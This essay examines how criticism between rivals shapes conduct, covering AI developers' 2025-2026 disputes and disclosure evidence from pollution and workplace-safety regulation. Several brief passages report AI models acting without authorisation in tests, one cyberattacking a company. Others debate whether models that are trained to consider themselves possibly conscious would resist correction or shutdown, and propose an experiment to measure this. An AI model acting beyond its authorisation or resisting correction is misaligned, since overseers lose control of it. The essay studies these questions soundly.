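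Survey experiments can test this reaction directly because researchers randomly choose who reads the criticism. In Terman's experiments, Americans largely supported international criticism on human rights unless the United States was the target. Criticism of their own country made them less willing to mobilise for human rights, as Keen reports.

Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2024), in *Whose critique matters?*, showed Jewish Israelis criticism of Israel's human rights record from an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American. Respondents agreed most with the Israeli. Criticism from either kind of American made them less supportive of improving human rights practices, while the same criticism from an Israeli did not. Respondents thought somewhat better of the Jewish Americans' intentions than of other Americans', but that did not prevent the backlash. Even the Israeli critic seemed less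 constructive to respondents when speaking to an international audience.

Most people never see most foreign criticism, however, and those who seek it out may differ from those who avoid it. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, tested this with 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021. Participants chose which of three articles they would like to read: one on American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, one on vaccinations for foreign students, and one on monster films. About a third chose the condemnation, and they were less nationalistic than the rest. Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned everyone to read either the condemnation or the film article, whatever they had chosen.

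Those who had wanted to read the hostile power's condemnation barely reacted to it. It made those who had not wanted to read it more satisfied with the central government (by 3 percentage points) and with local government (by 4.8), and more inclined to call China the best country in the world (by 3.2). But they did not think any better of the government's handling of COVID-19, and they became 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into it. A single measure of "backlash" would have missed this increased support for inquiries.

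The clearest contrary evidence concerns climate policy. For *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to imagine a future in which their country had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. They varied how much the government then did and whether many other countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows the percentage who approved of the government's conduct.

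| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 16 |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64 | 42 |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73 | 70 |

Criticism mattered most when the government had done part of what it promised. Without criticism, keeping the whole promise instead of a fifth of it raised the government's approval by only 9 points. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the gain was about 30 points. The effect held for supporters of both main parties but was stronger among Democrats. In a follow-up experiment, criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, which contradicts a central part of Terman's theory.

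Tingley and Tomz also tested how the government's reply affected approval. When it apologised and promised to do more, the fall in approval after a 5% cut shrank from 22 points to 8, even though it had not yet changed its policy. A defiant reply telling other countries to stop meddling regained little approval from this audience.

It isn't obvious why Americans rallied in one set of experiments and not in the other. Tingley and Tomz's respondents knew that their government had promised an exact figure, so they could easily judge that it had failed. The criticism they read came from "many countries", whereas the Chinese participants read an accusation from one hostile power. Climate policy may also affect national pride less than human rights or the origins of a pandemic do. These differences would favour a critic who can point to a specific promise and isn't speaking alone. The American scenario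 was hypothetical, though, and people may forgive a real government more easily.

The experiments support the claim that people listen more readily to members of their own group. They also show backlash in some countries and on some subjects, but they do not show that criticism from a rival generally backfires. Where it does, the measured changes in opinion are often only a few points.

### What silence costs

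Keen agrees with most of Terman's theory but warns against concluding that critics should keep quiet. In Keen's view, foreign governments' reluctance to condemn the Sudanese government during the famine of the late 1980s did great damage, and public exposure, when it finally came, helped end the famine. The exposure also led Sudan to move away from its Western allies, who lost influence there. In Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009, by contrast, Western governments kept up their contacts while the army attacked areas that the government had declared safe for civilians, and Keen argues that this engagement shaded into complicity.

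A competitor can criticise an AI developer publicly or privately. Private criticism spares everyone from having to defend their pride, but it cannot enlist customers, staff or legislators, and it leaves no public record. If the developer ignores it, the critic becomes another company that knew about the problem and did not warn the public.

Keen suggests that shaming can reform people when they share the critic's values, respect the critic and are criticized mildly rather than humiliated. Those conditions are hard to meet between hostile governments but may be easier to meet between people who do the same job.

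### How far the theory applies to AI developers

In *Beyond the Backlash*, another review of Terman's book, Cronin-Furman (2025) considers the book's insights about motives and multiple audiences relevant beyond relations between states. Much of the theory carries over to AI developers. Like rival governments, they have a motive for attacking each other that makes audiences suspicious, and a company that gives in to a competitor gets nothing from that competitor in return.

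Researchers at competing AI developers are more closely connected than people in rival governments. They often trained in the same university groups, publish at the same conferences and have friends at the other company. Many have worked for a competitor or will do so later. A researcher who attacks another company unfairly may lose a friend or a future job there. Some employees of rival companies are therefore closer to being allies, and by Terman's logic, the risk to these ties should make their criticism of each other's companies rarer and milder, and more believable when it comes.

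Some companies also depend on each other. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Terman and Voeten's result on arms sales suggests that a supplier's criticism would be unusually influential. It also suggests that outsiders might seldom hear such criticism, because both companies would have a valuable arrangement to protect.

Most AI users feel nothing close to national pride in the products they use. Paying customers don't usually feel insulted when a competitor criticises their chatbot, and they can switch to another in a few minutes. Defiance should therefore bring AI companies smaller rewards than it brings in politics, unless their customers or backers see the product as part of a cause.

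These similarities and differences suggest, first, that employees should persuade a rival's staff more than executives do. An executive speaks for a company that stands to gain, while a researcher speaks partly as a member of the same profession as the target's researchers. The closest parallel in the experiments is the Jewish American critic of Israel, who was neither an insider nor a complete outsider. Respondents credited such critics with good intentions but still reacted against the message, so criticism from a rival's employees may also provoke defiance. Former employees of the target may do better, since they have a stronger claim to be insiders. Investors, however, may take more notice of a chief executive, whose accusation could signal a lawsuit or a fight for customers.

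Criticism should also work better when the critic admits its own faults. Governments accused by rivals routinely reply that the critic is no better, as Iran did over the death penalty, and that reply is much weaker if the critic has already conceded the point. Marks went partway by acknowledging that Google and OpenAI had reporting problems, although those were not Anthropic's own faults. But Terman and Voeten found that governments were more likely to accept recommendations from countries with better human rights records than their own. A critic who admits a serious fault appears more honest but loses some standing to complain. Admissions should therefore help most when the fault is smaller than the one alleged, or when the critic has already corrected it.

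Companies led by founders with large, loyal followings are probably more likely to defy criticism. A founder with a controlling stake may not have to justify a public fight over safety to a board, as a hired chief executive would, and may gain admirers by refusing to give way. Elon Musk, for example, had a large following long before xAI existed and has a social network on which to address it. But admirers only help a company if they buy its products, work for it or influence people who do. A business customer deciding whether to use Grok has no reason to reward defiance, and xAI did eventually publish the model card its critics had asked for.

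Gruffydd-Jones's experiment suggests how to recognise this kind of defiance early. The specialists who read a researcher's complaint about a missing system card are unlikely to rally to the company. Few of the founder's admirers would look for the complaint themselves, so they will mostly hear of it if the founder repeats it, probably mockingly. A company that wants the matter to go away will say as little as possible, so a founder who gives a rival's criticism more publicity than the rival could has probably decided that defiance is advantageous.

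## Accusations and counter-accusations among AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Four days before the February 2026 Super Bowl, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's commercials, which most viewers had not yet seen, with a 420-word post on X. He called Anthropic dishonest and authoritarian, which is roughly the reaction Terman's theory predicts when a critic is also a competitor. Other disputes went differently. OpenAI strengthened a military contract within days of an outcry, and it subpoenaed critics it suspected of helping a competitor. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

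### Anthropic's advertisements and Altman's reply

Anthropic made four commercials mocking advertising in chatbot conversations, two of them for the Super Bowl, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In one, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer replies like a chatbot, asks for personal details and then advertises insoles with a discount code. OpenAI had confirmed in January that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT.

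*OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Anthropic explained its position. People often tell chatbots very personal things, and Anthropic thought using those details to serve advertisements would be disrespectful. Neither the White House promises nor the Seoul commitments mention advertising, so Anthropic was trying to establish a norm that OpenAI had never accepted.

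Altman had a fair point about the facts, because the commercials showed something OpenAI's advertising rules forbade. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had already announced that advertisements would be labelled, stay separate from ChatGPT's answers, have no influence on them, and not appear in chats about health or politics. But Altman devoted much of his post to Anthropic. He wrote that it served "an expensive product to rich people", blocked OpenAI and other companies from its coding tool, and now wanted to dictate its competitors' business models. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, added, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

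These replies turned a question about privacy into one about freedom, on which OpenAI's supporters could more easily defend it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on television that the campaign wasn't about OpenAI or any company other than Anthropic. That denial is hard to believe, and it let Anthropic make a damaging suggestion without having to show that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

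Altman did not give up advertising, but he told a large audience that OpenAI "would obviously never" run advertisements like those in the commercials. A user who later finds a sponsor's product in an answer can quote him. A company can therefore commit itself to a standard even in a counter-charge that rejects the critic. OpenAI had already chosen this standard, so the commercials probably only made more people aware of it.

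### How OpenAI came to change its Pentagon contract

Later that month the two companies clashed over military contracts, and this time OpenAI made concessions. In the last week of February, Altman said he supported Anthropic's refusal to sign a Pentagon contract that did not explicitly ban autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Fortune, 2026). On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own deal, which allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes".

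The next day, OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the contract contained more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also accused unnamed "other AI labs" of weakening their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

OpenAI based its case on control of the technology. It said the models would run only on cloud servers, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device.

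Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the opposite in a memo to more than 2,000 employees, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is supervising its decisions or whether the data it is analysing come from Americans, and that a user can misinform it. He judged such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He also pointed out that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, could on his own change the Pentagon policy that requires human involvement in firing weapons.

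OpenAI replied to that last point that its contract referred to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published clause only partly supports this. It cites a Pentagon directive by its 2023 date, but bars the models from directing weapons only where law or policy "requires human control", without specifying which version of that law or policy applies.

On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms. The table compares them with what it had published two days earlier.

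| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Could use the models within existing law | No use without a new agreement, by the Pentagon's assurance |
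| Autonomous weapons | No use where law or policy requires human control | No change |

Axios reported that Altman himself had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. He told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI may not have formally amended the contract when it announced the new language. It described the language as part of the agreement, but Axios's sources said the two sides had agreed on it without yet signing it. Two days after the announcement, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, complained to the San Antonio Observer that OpenAI had not released enough to verify its claims. The full contract remained unpublished.

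The new wording was a real but limited improvement on surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it significant but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Other lawyers worried about words such as "deliberate", because an agency that searches bulk data for foreign suspects and picks up Americans' records along the way can argue that it never deliberately tracked an American. The Pentagon may also have given up little. One of its officials told Axios that the added language showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, though the official had reason to say so after the Pentagon had agreed to a clause on it.

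Amodei's accusations did not cause the change. He wrote the memo on the Friday, but The Information published it on 4 March, two days after OpenAI announced the new terms. Anthropic's earlier conduct probably did matter, because it refused the contract and published its reasons, which showed OpenAI's staff and users what a stricter agreement would have to contain. Data bought from brokers had reportedly been a major obstacle in Anthropic's talks, and OpenAI's new terms covered such data. Critics could compare the two contracts, and Anthropic's objections were hard to dismiss as empty talk when it had just lost a large customer.

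The direct pressure came from employees and users, whom OpenAI depended on. Many of its employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people saw the post. Users were deleting the app. Both groups had begun supporting Anthropic before its chief executive attacked OpenAI, and they might have been slower to do so afterwards.

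In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that his main concern was to stop OpenAI's employees from believing Altman's account, and in the same passage called them "sort of a gullible bunch". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reported that the memo annoyed several people who had sympathised with Anthropic. The day after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not specifically retract the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were mostly for show. Altman replied indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

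Even that week, OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same contract terms. Anthropic's investors mostly wanted the quarrel to end. One person briefed on the matter described Anthropic's difficulty as "an ego and diplomacy problem". Investors, an audience that is supposed to be able to discipline careless developers, in this case put pressure on the company that was holding out for stricter limits.

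The norm did not spread to other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon announced further agreements for classified work. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX as companies that had accepted "lawful operational use". With so many willing suppliers, a customer that dislikes one developer's limits can buy from another, and criticism of any single supplier will do little to prevent that.

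### Subpoenas to critics suspected of helping a rival

The year before, OpenAI had taken a harder line against critics who were not competitors. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure itself into a more conventional business, and had worked on SB 53, a California bill to make developers publish safety information. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that the subpoena demanded Calvin's private communications about the bill.

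OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He had some grounds for asking, since Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting some of Musk's arguments and, Kwon said, had not fully disclosed its funding. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

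The breadth of the demands is harder to defend, because OpenAI asked for information it did not need to find out whether Musk was a donor. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul promises, also received one. He said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". By his account, it effectively asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes requests for the names of everyone who had ever funded some of the groups.

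The Decoder reported that Johnston suspected the timing was connected to the restructuring, which regulators in California and Delaware were about to rule on. Kwon called subpoenas a standard part of litigation. Outsiders can't establish OpenAI's motive, but a group of three people would have found the demand intimidating whatever the motive.

The most striking objection came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Writing in a personal capacity, he said "this doesn't seem great" and added that saying so might put his career at risk, Goldman reported. That remark suggests why such statements are rare. Achiam agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him using public information, and he warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Because he shared OpenAI's suspicion of Musk, colleagues could hardly dismiss him as Musk's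 ally when he objected to the company's methods.

Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. OpenAI did not concede any wrongdoing. Calvin kept quiet about his experience until the governor had signed the bill, because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow it. The subpoena may therefore have delayed public criticism.

Terman's theory concerns how targets of criticism treat their rivals, but the subpoenas suggest that rivalry can also harm critics who have nothing to sell. A developer with a determined competitor may come to suspect that the competitor is funding every complaint, and it can use that suspicion to justify legal demands. A company the size of Google can afford to answer them, but a small nonprofit barely can, so the critics whom audiences have most reason to trust are the least able to bear this kind of retaliation.

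### How Anthropic came to promise less

A company can also avoid being accused of breaking a promise by replacing it with a weaker one. In February 2026, the same month as the advertisements and the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic removed the commitments to pause unilaterally from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Some developers cited their competitors' likely conduct when they loosened safety pledges. Jacob Coxon attributed similar reasoning to his colleagues when he resigned from Anthropic, and Samuel Marks wrote that developers carry on partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported.

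This argument has some merit. If one developer stops for six months and four others continue, the dangerous model will probably still appear, perhaps from a company that takes fewer precautions. The cautious developer will also have lost revenue and influence. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none will pause. A promise that holds regardless of what competitors do is valuable because it removes this reason for not pausing.

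Under this argument, a developer that publicly calls its rivals reckless also strengthens its own excuse for not stopping, because the worse they are, the more harm it would do by leaving the field to them. Criticism of xAI over Grok 4 was meant to raise xAI's standards, but a developer can also use the same low opinion of a competitor to justify lowering its own.

Anthropic's competitors were badly placed to object to the change, since three of the largest had made similar ones. One would expect mutual silence when nearly every developer has the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, did object, and in November its charges still included the dropped commitment, which Anthropic had not restored. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its models acted without authorisation in tests. It can still choose to stop, but outsiders can no longer point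 to a rule requiring it to do so.

### The campaign against Anthropic's safety reputation

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

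Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center's announcement accused Anthropic of dropping its commitment to pause, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a central advantage. The charge about pausing is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two versions of the policy.

The signers were an unlikely coalition that included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the next evening. People who want AI development to stop rarely endorse the same text as people who want it to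 accelerate, and a shared commercial motive does not easily explain their agreement.

Only a few of the prominent signers had ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which had suffered a cyberattack by a model under test. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI when he defended it over Grok 4. Nobody named on the statement's website listed a current job at OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. The campaign's criticism therefore came mostly from outside the industry, though Anthropic's defenders could find reasons to suspect some of the people behind it.

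The statement is an odd way to enforce a norm. The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a reasonable complaint about hypocrisy, but it means that the developer with the most safety promises attracts an attack that a developer with none would avoid. Other companies may conclude that they should promise less. The signers also ask the public to reject what they call Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", rather than asking Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Anthropic can't easily do anything to satisfy them, because they condemn the company as a whole rather than a policy it could correct.

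It is unclear whether Anthropic replied. If it did not, little can be inferred from that, because American securities rules give companies strong reasons to avoid public arguments around a stock market listing. By early December it was too soon to judge whether the statement had affected Anthropic's conduct or its ability to recruit.

### When the companies disagree about the norm

In the disputes so far, both sides usually accepted that the norm mattered and argued about whether someone had broken it. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, instead attacked Anthropic for following a norm that he considers dangerous. In January 2026, Anthropic had published a long document, which it calls a constitution and uses in training, describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wrote in it that it did not know whether Claude was a "moral patient", a being whose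 interests count morally, and that the question was serious enough to justify caution.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AI systems do not feel, suffer or have preferences of their own. In his view, a model that learns in training that it may be conscious may also come to expect freedoms and protections, and will be much harder to control. Anthropic presents its caution as a responsible response to uncertainty, while Suleyman regards it as a threat to safety. Anthropic has published what it did and both sides agree on those facts, so more evidence about them would not settle the dispute.

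Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training two otherwise identical models, one with such passages and one without, and measuring how often each resists correction or shutdown. If the model trained with the passages resisted no more than the other, Suleyman's argument about control would be much weaker, even if nobody ever learns whether Claude is conscious. If it resisted more, Anthropic would face a conflict between two things it cares about, and an accusation backed by that result would give the company something specific to answer.

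Suleyman did not change his position after the essay. In December, EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that Suleyman would oppose them as long as he held his post. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever answered him directly. The dispute shows a disadvantage of openness. Suleyman quoted Anthropic's constitution page by page, which he could not have done with a developer that kept its training documents private.

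In September 2026 some critics attacked what leading AI developers were saying about safety. After Coxon's resignation, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown in AI development. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed safety worries as "made up", and that supporters of openly downloadable models were much less keen on a slowdown. The Italian developer Domyn accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety. These critics had interests too, since a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and rules written with the largest developers in mind could burden a smaller one.

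The evidence does not favour the charge that the companies are lying, if lying means not believing their own warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Coxon gave up equity to say something similar. A sincere warning can still be self-serving, and ABC News reasonably asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) what the two companies stood to gain from shaping the rules.

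Criticism can enforce a norm only if the developer being criticized can do something that would satisfy the critic. A developer accused of exaggerating danger can hardly clear itself by complying with safety norms, because publishing more about the risks of its models confirms the suspicion that it is spreading fear for profit. If it publishes less, other critics have grounds to say that it is hiding something.

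### How the responses compare with the theory

The table sorts the main disputes by how the target responded.

| Response | Dispute | Critics | Norm they invoked | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | OpenAI's staff and users, after Anthropic's refusal | Military contracts should ban mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Stronger terms on surveillance, none on weapons |
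| Counter-charge | Advertising in ChatGPT | Anthropic | Chatbots should not exploit personal conversations to sell things | None |
| Retaliation, as the critics saw it | OpenAI's subpoenas | Encode, the Midas Project | Developers should accept public oversight | No concession; Encode refused to comply |
| Weaker promise | Anthropic's commitment to pause | Center for AI Safety | A developer should stop if a model becomes too dangerous | Commitment still missing in November |
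| Silence, or no prominent reply | Anthropic's safety reputation | A broad coalition | A company's conduct should match its safety claims | Too early to judge |
| Silence, or no prominent reply | Anthropic's model-welfare policy | Suleyman | Developers should not train models to think they may be conscious | Still in dispute in December |

Several of these outcomes fit the predictions about rival critics. Executives used the harshest language, often about a competitor's character. Altman responded to the most openly commercial attack with a counter-attack. OpenAI made a concession only after its own staff and customers had joined the criticism, as one would expect if people listen to insiders more readily than to competitors. OpenAI also gave up little compared with what a pause in development would require, and Anthropic moved away from pausing.

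The theory's most alarming prediction, that a rival's criticism will produce defiance, has less support, since none of these disputes clearly shows it happening. OpenAI did go ahead with its advertising plan, but it had already announced that plan. Altman, a founder with a large following, could have presented the Pentagon deal as a victory over a self-righteous competitor, but he admitted to a mistake within three days. This may be because he was by then answering his own employees, so he could give way without appearing to surrender to Anthropic.

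These are selected public cases, and most became news because they involved insults, large contracts or famous names. They probably make developers look more combative than they are. Companies can warn each other privately, and several were in talks about safety by September 2026. Suppose rivals raise 40 complaints privately and settle 30, then publicise the 10 that failed and get results in 2. An outsider would see a success rate of 20%, although the critics had succeeded in 32 of 40 cases. Outsiders could also overestimate the success rate, because they don't see the private warnings that developers ignore.

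## What environmental disclosure shows about who must be listening

OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract after its employees and users objected, but it did not change its plans for advertising in ChatGPT in response to Anthropic's advertisements. The audience seems to matter a good deal, but a few disputes among AI companies can't show which audiences have power over a company or how they use it. Pollution disclosure offers far more evidence. Since 1989 governments and campaigners have published comparable figures on thousands of factories, and economists have studied how investors, neighbours and the factories responded. Those publishers had nothing to sell, so a competitor publishing the same facts would probably have less effect.

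### Toxic emissions and share prices

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans began asking what chemicals the factories near them were handling. Nobody had kept a record of what these factories released until a 1986 law required those above a certain size to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law only makes these emissions public and sets no limit on them.

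Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, checked whether journalists and investors learned anything new from the first emissions figures, released in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions. Shareholders in the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million per company on the day of the release, after adjusting for market movements. That is a small sum for a large manufacturer, but most of the emissions were legal and the government had only published the figures.

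*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen furthest later cut their toxic emissions by more than others in their industries, and had fewer and less serious oil and chemical spills. Managers may have been responding to investors who punished polluters. But investors may instead have marked down the companies they expected to face expensive clean-ups, in which case the fall in share price would have predicted the cut in emissions without causing it.

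*News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure*, a later study of press reports, found that bad environmental news reduced a company's market value by an average of 1.2%. For an AI developer worth $2 trillion, that would be $24 billion. But bad environmental news usually concerns damage already done or costs the company will have to pay, and a missing system card involves neither.

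Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and supporters of the inventory credited publicity, but other pollution rules also became stricter over those years. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, notes that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices, which cannot show why a plant changed its practices.

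Some of the reported fall was not a real reduction. Companies estimate many of their own figures, and Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller found in 1998 that some plants with large reported reductions had reclassified their recycling as a stage of production, which they did not have to report. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that some of the large drops companies reported did not appear in the readings. They also checked first digits. In many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings followed this pattern but the companies' figures did not, which suggests that some of those figures were guessed or even falsified.

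When an audience reacts to the pollution figures a company reports, the company can satisfy it by changing the plant or by changing the figures, and changing the figures is often cheaper. AI developers write their own system cards, and outsiders have no equivalent of the EPA's monitors for checking most of the results.

Earlier research had found that the inventory had no effect on households, according to Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary. This is surprising, because one would expect people living near a plant to care more than its shareholders do. Sanders did find an effect when the EPA added more data to the inventory. House prices suggested that people revised their view of how polluted their area was. They may have known about the pollution but not how much there was.

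Ohio required plants to put up a visible sign at every pipe that discharged into water, which anglers could read without downloading a database. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* estimates that this reduced violations by about a third and discharges by about 8%.

Newspapers can also discourage pollution. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions and released less. Campa argues that plants cut emissions in advance because coverage could drive customers away.

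### Indonesia's colours and India's leaves

In the 1990s, Indonesia's environment agency could not rely on inspectors or courts to enforce its rules. In 1995 it started a programme called PROPER, which graded factories on water pollution using five colours. Black meant a factory had made no real effort to control its pollution, red meant its efforts fell short of the legal standard, and blue meant it met the standard. Green and gold were for factories that went well beyond it. A bank manager or a newspaper reader could understand the grade without knowing chemistry.

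In June 1995 the agency publicly praised the five factories it had rated green and privately warned those rated red or black, giving them until December to improve before it published their grades. Some factories improved during those six months, before any public shaming. The number rated black fell from six to three and the number rated red from 115 to 108, while the number rated blue grew from 61 to 72.

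Those counts have no comparison group. In 2007, Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah compared rated factories with others outside the programme and estimated that PROPER cut two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32%. The response was quick and came mostly from factories with poor records. In a companion study, they found that foreign-owned factories responded more than private Indonesian ones, and that factories that had climbed from red to blue had less reason to improve further.

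The private warning worked because the factories could expect publication on a known date. A researcher who notices that a rival's system card is missing could do the same by writing to the rival first and saying when the public post will appear. The rival might prefer this, since it could publish the card without seeming to give in to a competitor.

The Centre for Science and Environment, a campaign group in Delhi, ran India's Green Rating Project without any official power. It rated the country's largest pulp and paper mills and awarded them up to five leaves. Powers, Blackman and colleagues (2008), in *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (final version published 2011), found that the ratings significantly reduced pollution from dirty mills but not from cleaner ones. Mills in wealthier communities responded more, as did mills whose owners had only one plant. A town that depends on its mill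 for work and can't afford lawyers may do nothing about the same rating, and an owner with a single mill has no other plants to rely on for its reputation.

### One press release and 210 inspections

None of these programmes chose at random whom to publicise, so doubts about cause and effect remain. The best causal evidence on publicity about companies comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but never told the public about the cut-off.

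A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference in publicity to study nearby workplaces in the same industry. OSHA had inspected and fined both groups of factories, so any difference between their neighbours should come from the publicity.

OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, so a simple comparison understates what a release does. Within 5 kilometres of a workplace fined just above the line, later inspections found 0.40 fewer violations on average. Johnson's method in effect divides one figure by the other:

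0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7

Each press release therefore led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection nearby. The table shows how the effect declined with distance, using figures from Johnson's appendix.

| Other workplaces in the same industry | Usual violations per inspection | Fall after a press release | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37% |
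| Within 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% estimate, which gets most of the attention, is imprecise. Within the usual margin of error, the true fall within 5 kilometres could be less than a fifth. The estimates for wider areas are smaller and more precise. The improvement showed no sign of fading over three years, and workers at nearby workplaces also suffered fewer injuries, so their employers had improved more than their paperwork.

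Johnson also calculated that OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to achieve as much as a single press release. This figure depends heavily on how wide an area is counted. It covers workplaces within 50 kilometres, where about 311 inspections follow each release. In a 2017 draft, Johnson counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, of which OSHA inspected about 20 per release, and arrived at 40, which would still make a press release very effective. Johnson acknowledged in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that the figure of 210 rested on some assumptions.

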